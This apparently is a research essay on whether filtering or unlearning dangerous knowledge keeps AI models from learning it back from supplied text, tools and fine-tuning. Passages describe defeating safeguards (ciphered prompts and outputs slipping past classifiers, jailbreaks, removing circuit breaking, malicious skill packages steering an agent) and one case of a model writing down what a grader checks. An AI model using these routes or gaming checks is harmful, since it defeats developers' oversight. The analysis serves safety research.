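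A model would show a stronger ability if it discovered something that nobody had written down. Levine and colleagues suggest testing whether vintage models can arrive at inventions made after their cutoffs, such as Igor Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935. They also mention that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. A model that could discover a withheld subject would not need to be given any material on it. Nothing in the coding results suggests that talkie is close to doing this.

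### Improving from one task to the next

Most of these tests treat each problem separately, so a model gains no advantage from the problems it has already solved. People improve at work because they remember. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* is designed to measure this kind of improvement in AI systems. It has 301 tasks in six sequences. A system keeps what it has accumulated as it works through a sequence, and the benchmark rewards it for applying what it learned earlier.

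Snorkel AI evaluated 12 systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 using in-context learning earned the highest average reward, 0.196, followed by GPT-5.4 with 0.189. They differed more in average gain, which the benchmark reports separately, with 0.241 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.189 for GPT-5.4. Claude Code, a program that gives Sonnet 4.6 tools for working on software, achieved the same gain as Sonnet 4.6 with in-context learning but a slightly lower reward, at a higher cost. The leading systems improved with experience even though their weights stayed fixed.

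These are not the newest models. Sonnet 4.6 still leads Snorkel AI's continual learning ranking, while another ranking on its site includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The score of 0.196 may therefore not be the best that current systems can do.

With the note-writing programs described earlier, a model that learned a withheld subject poorly on its first attempt might be able to use it after 50 attempts, if the notes record what worked. The limit created by withholding the subject would then weaken gradually. A developer who tested only the first attempt would still think the model lacked the skill.

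### How long a limit lasts and how good the learning must be

Talkie's slow improvement suggests that developers should measure a limit's strength again for each new model. A developer might filter a subject out of the training text and find that the model learns almost nothing about it from a textbook. The next model, trained on the same filtered text with ten times as much computing, might learn more from the same textbook, so the limit would be weaker even though the filter was just as good. How much weaker is hard to predict, since the coding trend is gradual while scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply. That steep rise can't be credited to scale alone, because the new models differed in more than size.

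Whether a weak ability to learn matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. A model with a 1% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt has a 63% chance of writing at least one over HumanEval's 100 attempts, if they are independent. Someone who can run every program and keep the one that works may find such a model useful. A user who asks for a chemical procedure can't easily test 100 versions, and some of the wrong ones might injure them, so the relevant figure for that user is the 1%.

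An expert might immediately see the missing step in an answer that passes 15 of its 16 checks, but a beginner would not know that anything was missing. All-or-nothing scores like CL-bench's are a reasonable guide to what beginners could do alone with a model's answer, though they underestimate its value to experts. A limit meant to stop beginners could therefore hold for some time after a model starts to learn the withheld subject, while a limit meant to slow experts might already have failed.

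## Tools and procedures learned from documentation

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave models unfamiliar documents. In ordinary work, the document is often a description of a tool, which is any program a model can use by writing a request in the right form, such as a search engine, a calculator or a firm's booking system.

### How a model uses a tool it has never seen

Suppose a railway company wants a model to cancel tickets with a program that the company wrote last month.

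1. The harness puts a description of the program in the context. It gives the program's name, explains what the program does, and lists what it needs, which is a booking reference and a reason.
2. A passenger asks to cancel a trip and types in a reference. The model writes a call, a line of text containing the program's name, the reference and the reason.
3. The harness detects the call, runs the program and adds the result to the context. This time the result is an error message, because references have eight characters and the passenger typed seven.
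4. The model reads the message and asks the passenger for the missing character. It then writes a corrected call, and the program cancels the ticket.

Throughout, the model only writes text, and it gets part of what it needs from the description and part from the error message. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) covers the harder case of tools with poor descriptions, which a model has to learn by watching what they do. According to the paper, such tools are common in deployed systems, and even the creators of a search engine may not know the best way to use it.

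### Documentation or demonstrations

In 2023, developers usually introduced a model to a new tool by putting a few demonstrations in the prompt, each pairing a request with the right calls. In *Tool Documentation Enables Zero-Shot Tool-Usage with Large Language Models*, Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether documentation could replace these demonstrations.

To test models on tools they could not have seen, researchers renamed 200 commands for controlling Google's cloud computing service. For example, *gcloud compute create*, which sets up a virtual machine, became *llmvm compute make*. The researchers then wrote 50 questions that each needed at least two commands. The manuals were too long for one prompt, so a simple word-matching search picked out the most relevant passages.

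The answers received F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall if a model leaves out correct commands or adds wrong ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.13 with no help, at best 0.19 with demonstrations, and 0.45 with documentation. Adding demonstrations to the documentation lowered the score slightly, to between 0.42 and 0.44. An older model, text-davinci-002, scored 0.02, 0.05 and 0.37 in the same three conditions.

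A few demonstrations cannot cover 200 commands. In one case, the demonstrations covered copying data but not setting the port number, and the model wrote *-P*, an option from an ordinary Linux command. When given the manual, it correctly wrote *--port*.

Documentation helped less when the model did well without it. On a set of science questions with seven tools, it raised accuracy only from 78.3% to 79.9%. But on a test of reasoning about pairs of pictures with 20 image-processing tools, the model scored zero without demonstrations or documentation and 63.4% with documentation alone.

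Both models are long out of date, and a score of 0.45 is too low for anyone who needs working commands. Scores rose with the manual's length up to about 600 words, then fell.

### Software that changed after training

Researchers can also test a model on software newer than its training data, without inventing or renaming anything. Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions, and their maintainers keep adding functions and changing old ones.

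For *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared releases of Python libraries from before and after the end of 2023 and wrote tasks that needed the new or changed functions. They kept a task for a given model only if that model failed it three times without help. Their main test gave a Qwen coding model with 7 billion weights 1,670 tasks on 856 functions. To pass, a program had to run and call the function as the reference solution did, so the model could not pass by getting the same result from an older function.

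| What the prompt contained about the function | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| An explanation of how it works | 3.2% |
| Its name and the inputs it takes | 43.0% |
| Its source code | 50.0% |
| Examples of its use | 67.2% |
| Examples, name and inputs | 69.5% |
| All of these | 71.4% |

As in the translation experiments, examples helped far more than explanations. Explanations probably scored very low because someone can explain what a function does without giving the name that a program has to use. The advantage of examples does not contradict Hsieh and colleagues' result, because their demonstrations missed many of the commands that the questions needed, while Liu and colleagues supplied examples of the function each task required.

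Examples alone were not enough when an existing function had changed. Adding the function's name and inputs raised the pass rate from 61.2% to 71.4% for changed functions, but by less than one point for entirely new ones. The model may have needed an explicit statement of the new rules to stop following the old ones.

Liu and colleagues also dropped any task that a stronger model failed with all the information, so the test leaves out functions that nobody could learn from their documentation. In a harder version, a search program had to find the information among entries for many functions, and the pass rate fell considerably, even on tasks where the search found the right entry. Fine-tuning the model on other functions helped it use documentation for unfamiliar ones but helped little without documentation, much as Šnajdr and colleagues found for Kalamang.

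Outdated knowledge was a larger obstacle in *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 older models, including GPT-4o mini, on 270 changes that library maintainers made after December 2023. The models had to write programs using the updated functions. With only a short description of the change, about 75% of the programs tried to use the update, and 43% of those ran, or roughly a third of all attempts. Full documentation raised the share that ran to 66%. Prompting the models to reason first or to check their own code added about 11 points. Some of the failed programs still used the old function.

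Filtering a subject out of the training data avoids this conflict, but a model could still wrongly apply a habit from a related subject, as GPT-3.5 did with the port number.

### Instruction packages for agents

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (October 2025) introduced a common format for giving agents the knowledge they lack. An Agent Skill is a folder that contains a file of written instructions and, optionally, other documents and small programs. At the start of a task, the model's context holds only the name and a short description of each skill. The model opens the full instructions if they seem relevant, and other files in the folder if it needs them.

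One of Anthropic's own packages deals with PDF files. Claude could already understand PDFs but had trouble filling in forms. The package has separate instructions for forms and a Python program that lists a form's fields. Claude can run the program without reading it or the PDF into its context. Anthropic published the package format as an open standard that December, and within days the programmer Simon Willison noted that OpenAI had added it to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent (Willison, 2025).

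*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) measured how much such packages help agents. Agents attempted 87 professional tasks in fields such as finance, natural science and cybersecurity. Most of the tasks would take a human specialist more than an hour. Each agent attempted every task three times with relevant packages available and three times without, and a program checked the results. The packages had to give guidance for a whole class of problems and could not contain the answer. The task instructions never mentioned the packages, so the agent had to find and open them itself.

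The average success rate across 18 combinations of model and harness rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4.1 and 25.7 percentage points. Packages of standard length added 21.5 points, while the longest and most comprehensive added 0.7, although only five tasks had packages of that kind.

For three combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own package in one session and use it in another.

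| Model and harness | No package | Package chosen by people | Package written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 34.9% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.5% |

The models did worse with packages they had written themselves than with none. This is weak evidence that a model cannot write down knowledge it does not have, though that may well be true. In 10 of the 12 Codex and Gemini runs that Li and colleagues examined, the agent never looked at the package. In Claude Code, writing the package sometimes used up effort that the task needed. The clearest success came from a package in which the model had written down what the checking program would look for, which amounted to an answer key.

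The gain of 16.6 points is also larger than a typical user should expect. Reviewers rejected candidate tasks on which the packages made no measurable difference, and Li and colleagues chose high-quality packages, which averaged 10.1 on their 12-point scale, compared with 6.2 for public ones. They call their own test an optimistic scenario. *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) uses the same paired design on public packages for software engineering, 49 of them according to the survey *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026). According to *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026), the gains there were limited, and some packages made results worse by conflicting with the project at hand. Figures from different papers may not be comparable either, because the set of tasks in SkillsBench has changed since its first version. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns against setting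 its own results beside earlier ones for that reason.

### Turning a long document into instructions

The models that wrote packages for SkillsBench had little to draw on except their own knowledge and the task files. Si, Zhao and colleagues (April 2026) tried the same idea in *From Context to Skills*, but gave the models a document to work from, using the contexts in CL-bench.

Their system has a model study a document by testing itself. One copy of the model writes questions about the document and criteria for marking the answers. Another copy answers the questions, and GPT-5.1 marks the answers. Other copies look at the failures, work out what knowledge was missing, and revise a short set of instructions for the copy that answers. The copy that writes the questions also gets revised instructions, to keep its questions hard. After five rounds, the system keeps the version of the answering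 copy's instructions that did best on a mixture of the hardest and easiest questions. The model then attempts the real CL-bench tasks with both those instructions and the whole document in its context.

The share of tasks solved rose from 11.1% to 16.5% for GPT-4.1, from 21.1% to 25.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 18.2% to 21.4% for GPT-5.2. Most of the improvement came from testing and revising, since the models gained only about one point each when they wrote their instructions in a single pass. More rounds did not always help. GPT-4.1 solved 15.9% of the tasks with the instructions from the first round alone but 14.7% with those from the fifth, because the questions had become more extreme and the model had revised the instructions to fit them.

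The document was in the context in every condition, so the instructions added no information but helped the model use the text it already had. A limit seen with a plain prompt can therefore weaken when the model has time to study the text, as it can with better software. The improvement was modest, and even the best of the three models failed about three-quarters of the tasks. GPT-5.1 graded both the practice questions and the final answers, so part of the gain may come from instructions that suited the grader.

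Instructions written by GPT-5.1 raised GPT-4.1 to 16.1%, nearly as much as GPT-4.1's own instructions did. GPT-5.1 reached 23.1% with GPT-4.1's instructions, compared with 25.8% with its own. A stronger model could prepare a document for a weaker one, but in this test that worked no better than letting the weaker model prepare it.

### What a success with a tool means

An agent that completes a task with an unfamiliar tool may have learned to use it, may already have known a similar tool, or may have relied on the tool to do the task. Each explanation has different consequences for a capability limit.

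Liu and colleagues give the best evidence of learning, because their model had to use one particular function, failed without information about it, and passed more or fewer tasks depending on what the prompt said about it. But the model learned very little, since it already knew Python and had used thousands of other functions. The prompt only added one more function's name and the right way to supply its inputs.

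Existing knowledge probably explains more of the other results. Hsieh and colleagues renamed Google's commands but kept their logic, so a model that had read about the originals needed the manual mainly for the new names. One SkillsBench task was to find river stations at risk of flooding. Agents succeeded 1.9% of the time without a package and 68.5% with one that specified the statistical method used by the United States Geological Survey. The method is standard, and the models may well have read about it in pretraining without connecting it to the task. If so, the package helped them apply something they already knew, which Pan and colleagues would call task recognition.

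Google's *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* reported a still larger effect in March 2026. With a package of instructions about Google's own developer software, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 28.2% to 96.6%. The test counted an answer as a failure if it used one of Google's older software kits. Much of the low starting score may therefore come from the model using outdated kits, which a package could correct by specifying the right one. Older Gemini models gained much less from the same package, so the benefit also depended on a model's ability to apply the instructions.

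In other cases the tool supplied the ability. Hsieh and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the manuals for several recent image-processing programs and asked it to replace a bench in a photograph with a blue sofa. It wrote a short program in which one tool found the bench, another traced its outline and a third painted the sofa. GPT-3.5 had worked out how to combine the tools, but it had not learned to edit pictures itself. Similarly, Li and colleagues found ready-made programs, with settings already tuned, in some of the packages that helped most. They did not measure how much of the gain came from the programs and how much from the written instructions.

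A developer should not count work done by a tool when measuring what a model has learned, but has to count it when measuring what a user can achieve, because the user gets the same result whether the model or the tool does the work. An ability that depends on a tool is lost when the tool is no longer available, unlike the ability to carry out a procedure from written instructions alone.

### Supplying missing knowledge as routine

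Everyday practice is better evidence than laboratory tests for premise 3, that material on a withheld subject will reach the model. Li and colleagues counted 2,014,000 packages in spring 2026, up from about 37,000 in January, although the total includes some that appear in more than one source. About 60% of the packages they could download were a single file of instructions.

Large companies now write such material for models as part of selling software. *Improve coding agents' performance with Gemini API Docs MCP* (Nguyen, 2026) presented a Google service that gives agents current documentation, because they otherwise write outdated code based on old training data. Three weeks later, *Level Up Your Agents* (O'Keefe, 2026) announced an official collection of packages for Google's products. The owners of this software write, test and deliver the text because they want models to learn it. A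 dangerous subject has no such sponsor, so a user might have to assemble the material alone. But anyone can use the format, and Anthropic warns that a malicious package could direct Claude to take actions its user did not intend.

Deployed use lacks controls because a firm that installs a package seldom repeats the same job without it and has no reason to check whether the model already knew the procedure. SkillsBench compares results with and without packages, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant text of the same length, so some of the gain could come from having more text in the context. These studies also did not compare the agents with people who had the same manual.

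The knowledge in these packages was also missing by accident, because it was too new for the training data or too specialised to appear there often. The models had still learned the related background knowledge. A model trained on broadly filtered data would have less of that background to help it follow a manual.

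## Experiments on models whose knowledge was withheld or removed

Nobody deliberately withheld the knowledge in those instruction packages from the models. A direct test of the argument needs a model from which a subject was deliberately withheld and an otherwise identical model that learned it. Such pairs are rare because making them means paying for pretraining more than once. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained a family of such models in *Deep Ignorance*.

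### Training without the subject

The subject was dual-use biology, which has good uses but could also help someone do harm. The researchers used only a harmless proxy, WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote the questions about knowledge that is related to the dangerous kind but safe to publish.

Each model has 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general text, and the last 50 billion were a mixture with more specialist and instructional material. One model read everything. For the others, the researchers built a filter with two stages:

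1. A program searched each document for about 6,000 terms typical of the unwanted literature. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training text, which was true of about 92% of the documents for the main part of training.
2. A classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to belong to the unwanted subject. It could rescue harmless documents that happened to share the vocabulary.

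The strong version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed everything the word search caught. The weak version did the same for the first 500 billion tokens but used the classifier for the last 50 billion. Building and running even the full two-stage filter took less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model.

The researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their classifier usually removed any document with more than about a 1% chance of being on the subject. A 50% threshold would have removed only 0.94% of the documents in the main part of training, compared with 8.42% for the word search alone, so most of the documents withheld from the models were probably harmless.

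The researchers tested the models in two ways. In one, the model chose between four possible answers. In the other, it never saw the answers side by side, and the researchers measured the probability it assigned to each one separately. This second version is harder to pass by guesswork. Guesswork is a problem with these questions because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the original set, so the researchers also dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

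| Filter | Documents removed, main part / last part | Biology, options shown | Biology, options hidden | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 8.42% / 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 8.42% / 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

Random guessing gives 25%, and the filtered models did no better with the options hidden. With the options shown, they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. That remaining lead might come from passages the filter missed, knowledge of ordinary biology, or clues in the wording. The unfiltered model was not very good either, so filtering could withhold only a modest ability.

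Filtering hardly reduced the models' general knowledge. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a shorter account on the group's blog, reports that removing so much text did surprisingly little harm, and suggests that developers are more likely to filter too little than too much.

### Teaching the subject back by further training

People can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so O'Brien and colleagues tested how much of the missing subject the filtered models could learn this way. They trained them on the kind of scientific papers the test questions came from, for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text restored none of the missing knowledge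 in the filtered models.

The researchers were cautious about this result. Computing is a weak barrier, because anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more at little extra cost. They expected good text to be the scarce resource. The WMDP questions and accompanying papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a truly dangerous collection might be much harder to assemble. The limit therefore still depends on premise 3, but fine-tuning needs far more material than a prompt does. EleutherAI claims only that filtering makes models resistant, and hopes this is enough against people with little data.

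Filtering pretraining data seems to work better for withholding knowledge than for preventing bad behaviour. When other researchers filtered out toxic or otherwise harmful text, the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can be rude or attempt a harmful request without precise information, whereas exact scientific facts come from a small part of the training text and so are easier to withhold.

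### The same subject with the page supplied

In the test most relevant to the argument, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 scientific papers. They wanted questions that an expert could answer without the abstract and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it.

The filtered models scored close to chance in the closed-book version. In the open-book version, which put the abstract in the prompt, they did almost as well as the model trained on unfiltered data. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may exist because a model does best when it can combine a passage with knowledge from its training.

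Further training on 300 million tokens did not close the filtered model's gap with the unfiltered model, but adding a single paragraph to the prompt nearly did. The results are compatible because the paragraph had to supply only one answer, while the training had to teach a whole field. To get a filtered model to answer a thousand different questions, a user would have to find the right paragraph for each one or give the model a search tool that could.

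A prompt on the right subject did not help the filtered models much unless it contained the answer. O'Brien and colleagues also gave the models 16 questions with their answers and then asked a different one. The filtered models still did fairly poorly, especially when they were not shown the answer options. Sixteen facts about a subject seldom imply another, just as knowing 16 Kalamang words would not let anyone work out the word for "fish".

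The open-book result shows that a model can answer questions about a subject missing from its weights when it is given text on that subject. This is stronger evidence that the model can read than that it can learn. The test is like giving a model the rulebook for nine men's morris and asking how many men each player has. The questions did not require a model to apply an abstract to a new case, combine two abstracts, or notice that a result in one was doubtful.

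It is also weak evidence about danger, because the researchers designed the questions so that a non-expert with the abstract would not need the model. They make a similar point about search tools, which a person could use directly. A filtered model would add to the danger if it could do something with a passage that its user could not, such as explaining a difficult paper or working out a step it left out.

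The twin model is the most useful feature of the experiment because the difference in the twins' open-book performance shows how much worse a reader does without the background. The difference was small when the task was to look up an answer. It could be much larger for a task that needs the background at every step, and researchers could measure it with the same pair of models.

### Why circuit breaking also blocked the passage

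In the open-book test, models with circuit breaking were the one clear exception, because they resisted answering even when the abstract contained the answer.

As a model reads, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations, and the next layer works from those. Circuit breaking adds a small set of trained weights at several layers. The training has two aims. On ordinary text, the activations should stay as they were. On text about the unwanted subject, they should become orthogonal to what they were, which means at right angles to them, as north is to east. If h is the original list of numbers and h′ the new one, the aim is

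h · h′ = 0

where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. A large positive total would mean that the new activations still pointed much the same way as the old ones. A total of zero means that they carry nothing in the old direction, so the later layers receive little usable information about what the text was about.

A model has to process text about the subject whether it recalls a fact from its weights or reads it in a prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts that processing in both cases, which explains the open-book result. Filtering leaves the model's ability to process the subject mostly intact and removes only what it would have remembered. Circuit breaking is an attempt to make premise 2 of the argument false for one subject.

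Circuit breaking also stops a doctor who pastes in a harmless abstract on the blocked subject from getting a useful answer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that filtering alone has an advantage here for a company that runs the model on its own computers. The company could give only trusted users access to a library of dual-use papers and serve everyone with the same filtered model. With circuit breaking, it would need a second version of the model for the trusted users.

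Circuit breaking is also much less durable than filtering when someone can change the weights, and EleutherAI describes it as easy to remove. The researchers expected the two defences to complement each other, and models with both did best on several tests. However, attacks that combined methods defeated every defence the researchers tested.

### Unlearned models that cannot read the answer

Circuit breaking is meant to stop a model from processing a subject. Other methods of removing knowledge from a model unintentionally have a similar effect. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2026) tested six unlearning methods on two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion weights. They trained each model on questions and answers about invented authors, who could not have appeared in its pretraining data, and then made it unlearn 5% of that material.

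All six unlearning methods made the models worse at using the removed facts when the prompt contained them. On the smaller model, scores fell by between 15.5% and 100% compared with the same model before unlearning. On the larger model, five of the methods lowered scores by between 13.4% and 100%, while the sixth did much less harm. One question was where an invented writer, Hina Ameen, grew up and how it might have influenced her work, and the prompt included the answer Karachi. After one kind of unlearning, the smaller model answered Tokyo, and after another it produced a string of meaningless syllables.

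The researchers explain this by the way the methods work. Most of them penalise the model for producing the removed material, and the penalty spreads to any situation in which that material comes up, including reading it. They proposed a remedy that adds one term to the training. The quantity that training tries to make small becomes

−a × (error on the material to forget) + b × (error on the material to keep) + c × D

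Here a, b and c set the balance between the three aims. The minus sign means that training increases the error on the material to be forgotten. D measures how far the model's next-token predictions differ from the original model's when both are given a question and the passage that answers it. Training therefore pushes the model to fail when it has to answer from memory and to behave as it did before when it is given the passage.

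The table gives the results for three of the methods. NPO trains the model to avoid the removed answers. RMU pushes its activations on the removed text towards random values. UNDIAL trains it towards altered answers. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1.

| Model and method | From memory | Passage in the prompt | Passage in the prompt, with the added term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion weights, NPO | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
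| 2 billion weights, RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| 2 billion weights, UNDIAL | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 8 billion weights, NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 8 billion weights, RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 8 billion weights, UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

RMU removed the facts most thoroughly and did the most damage to reading, but the last column shows that a model can lose the facts and still be able to read. With the added term, the RMU models still scored only 0.01 from memory but could read almost perfectly. The added term made NPO slightly less effective at removing the facts, as scores from memory rose from 0.19 to 0.25 on the smaller model and from 0.14 to 0.20 on the larger.

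Peng and colleagues were thinking of copyrighted books and personal records. Someone who asks a company to delete their details from a model may still want the model to read a form they paste in, so the damage is a fault to repair for such material. A developer who wants to keep a model away from a dangerous subject might prefer the damage and leave out the extra term.

But that developer would be relying on a side effect, and the study gives little evidence of how far it extends. The passages mostly restated the removed answers. In one example, the model treated with RMU also failed when the passage used different words or required a simple inference. The study doesn't show whether a model made to forget one set of papers on a subject would be equally unable to read a new paper on it.

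### Removed, hidden or broken

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like a stronger case of examples in the prompt failing to restore removed knowledge. The researchers made a model with 6 billion weights unlearn arXiv abstracts and computer code through 100 successive requests. Its accuracy on the removed material fell from 78.9% to zero, and putting five examples of that material in the prompt raised it to only 0.01%.

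This is weak evidence that removal can survive a prompt, because the researchers class the model's condition as catastrophic forgetting, meaning that it also lost material it was meant to keep. At a slightly gentler setting of the same method, accuracy on the retained material fell from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the share of school mathematics problems the model solved fell from about 40% to zero. A model in that state can't do much with any prompt. The five examples also came from the removed collection and did not contain the answers to the test items, so this was a different test from the one using Peng and colleagues' passages.

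After further training, the model's accuracy on the removed material returned to 78.2%, so the knowledge was not gone. Xu and colleagues examined activations across the model's layers and found that in recoverable cases like this one, the internal structure had changed little even when the scores had collapsed. Small changes near a model's output can ruin its answers while leaving most of what it learned in place. After a single unlearning request, the models lost only part of their accuracy on the removed material and usually regained most of what they had lost.

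The researchers classify the outcomes of unlearning by whether the loss can be reversed and whether it spreads to other knowledge. Developers want a loss that is permanent and confined to the target, but the researchers never saw one in their main experiments. They saw what looked like one, which they call "seemingly irreversible", only when they used a method that changes just the most influential weights and restricted the material used for further training.

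Some of the confusion comes from the word unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the word for changes that make a model behave as if it had been trained from the beginning without the text in question. They class methods that distort a model's activations, as both RMU and circuit breaking do, as obfuscation. Lower scores on questions about the removed subject cannot distinguish unlearning from obfuscation, because a model that refuses to answer, one that has become confused and one that never learned the subject can all score zero.

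By that standard, the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are what perfect unlearning would produce, and they used the supplied abstracts well. This agrees with Shumailov and colleagues' argument about ununlearning, at least for questions whose answers are in the text. The experiments also qualify their claim that imperfect removal cannot be safer than perfect removal. Filtering was a weaker defence against a passage in the prompt than disrupting the model's processing, either by circuit breaking or by a damaging method of unlearning.

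A developer has to specify what a limit is meant to prevent. If the knowledge is simply absent, the limit holds up better against further training and the model stays useful for everything else, but the model can still use the knowledge when a passage in the prompt supplies it. Disrupting how the model handles the subject can stop it from using such a passage, but this is easier to reverse and may harm legitimate work on the subject. The two kinds of limit would score about equally on a test that uses only closed-book questions.

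### Inferring what the filter took out

In the experiments described so far, someone had to show the model the missing text or train the model on it. A model might also recover a withheld fact from the text that the filter left in. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who wants to remove from a model the fact that Paris is the capital of France. They ask whether the model should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. If the model retains that statement and the fact that the tower is in Paris, the two together imply the fact the developer removed.

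Treutlein, Choi and colleagues studied this kind of inference in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). In one experiment, they fine-tuned a language model on text that gave only the distances between an unnamed city and well-known cities. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer further questions about it, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out its reasoning.

The documents identified the unnamed city only when combined. The distance from one known city places it somewhere on a circle, the distance from a second leaves two possible points, and a third distance usually decides between them. Each document was harmless by itself and would have passed a filter that looked for the city's name.

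Here the model combines the information during training, whereas in the tiger example a user supplies the definition in the prompt. The limit may therefore have failed before anyone uses the model, and a developer who monitors what users type would see nothing unusual. Premise 1 of the argument fails because the filter did not withhold the fact.

The effect was unreliable, though, particularly with smaller models and more complicated facts, and the researchers arranged the hints so that nearly every document pointed towards the answer. In ordinary pretraining text, the hints would be scattered among billions of unrelated sentences. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, models with 6.9 billion weights scored near chance on closed-book tests, which suggests that they did not infer much of the withheld biology from the remaining 90% or so of the documents. A larger model might infer more from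 the same text, but finding out would require a closed-book test of that model.

Another experiment by the same researchers shows how related text can raise a score without supplying any facts. They hoped that teaching a filtered model false information about the subject would protect it further, so they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the scientific papers with errors and mixed the results into the last part of training. One version had subtle errors, and the other was changed so heavily that the text kept returning to school-level cell biology. The models became slightly slower to learn the subject in later training, but the false papers gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions.

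False papers should not teach a model correct answers, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the papers made the models familiar enough with the language of biology to exploit clues in the questions. If so, some of the knowledge that models appear to show on any closed-book test may be test-taking skill, which could also explain some of the filtered models' remaining lead over chance. To test whether a model has inferred a withheld fact, developers therefore need questions that it can't answer by guessing from general familiarity with the subject.

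### Model size, practised skill and frontier models

All these experiments used small models. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training when their unfiltered model passed 50% on the public version of the biology test, and they say their models are weaker than other public models of similar size. Peng and colleagues used models with up to 8 billion weights and Xu and colleagues used models with up to 14 billion, far fewer than GPT-3 had. O'Brien and colleagues leave the question of how the effects of filtering change with scale to later work.

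It is hard to guess whether the gap between a filtered model and its unfiltered twin would narrow or widen with size. A larger filtered model should understand more of a supplied passage with less background knowledge, and it can combine more hints from its training data. But the unfiltered twin would improve too, and the gap might widen on hard tasks, because a strong model makes better use of the background knowledge that its filtered twin lacks. As with talkie and programming, researchers would need to train a series of filtered models of increasing size to see a trend.

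These experiments barely tested practised skill. Most of the questions had short answers that a model could select or copy. No one gave a filtered model a manual and then asked it to plan a piece of work, deal with something unexpected, or correct its own mistake. Scores on such tasks could be far below the open-book scores, since models in CL-bench failed most of the tasks even when they had the necessary text.

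Removing knowledge is also harder when a model has learned a skill from it. Yoon and colleagues describe a model that learns from a set of worked mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. After unlearning, the model may no longer reproduce those solutions but still solve other hard problems using the methods it learned from them. The removal would pass a test that checked only for the original answers. If the skill were dangerous, the general method would matter more than the examples.

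A better experiment would give a filtered model and its unfiltered twin the same textbook on a harmless withheld subject, such as a board game or a system of bookkeeping. Both would then attempt tasks of increasing difficulty, from finding a rule to using it in a case the book does not cover. The gap between their scores would show how much the limit hinders learning at each level. As with the translation tests, a comparison with people who had only the book would show how much the model adds.

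Outsiders cannot run this experiment on frontier models, because it requires one model trained with the subject and one trained without it. By August 2025, several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their training text. According to O'Brien and colleagues, none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. A company that trains a large model on filtered text usually has no reason to train an unfiltered version as well. Without one, it can measure what its model does with a supplied passage, but it can't tell how much of any failure comes from the missing knowledge and how much from the difficulty of the task.

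## Limits on learning itself and on what the system can read

The filtered biology models answered well once a passage was in the prompt. A developer who wants a limit to hold even then must either keep the passage away from the model or make the model worse at learning from it. Both make the model less useful.

### Checks on inputs and outputs

A company that runs a model on its own computers can check what goes in and what comes out. Typically, one classifier scores the prompt and any documents before the main model receives them, and another scores the answer before the user sees it. If either score passes a threshold, the company blocks the exchange. Rathi and Radford note that low-effort jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a safeguard, have defeated such checks. When the weights are public, anyone can run the model without the classifiers.

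Checks work better when the model lacks the relevant knowledge, because it then needs a passage on the subject in its context, where a classifier can read it too. A model that already knows the subject can answer a short question that looks innocent. Rathi and Radford add that an advanced model without the knowledge would have to reason about the subject at length in writing, which gives a classifier much more text to check.

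Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) explained in *LLM Censorship* why no such check can be complete. Because a model follows instructions, a prompt can work like a program. A user might ask for an answer in cipher, so that the output looks like nonsense until decoded. The check would have to work out what every possible output could be turned into. Computer scientists have long known that no program can decide, for every other program, whether its output has a given meaning, and a check on a sufficiently capable model faces the same barrier. A user could also paste in a manual written in cipher, if the model can decode it.

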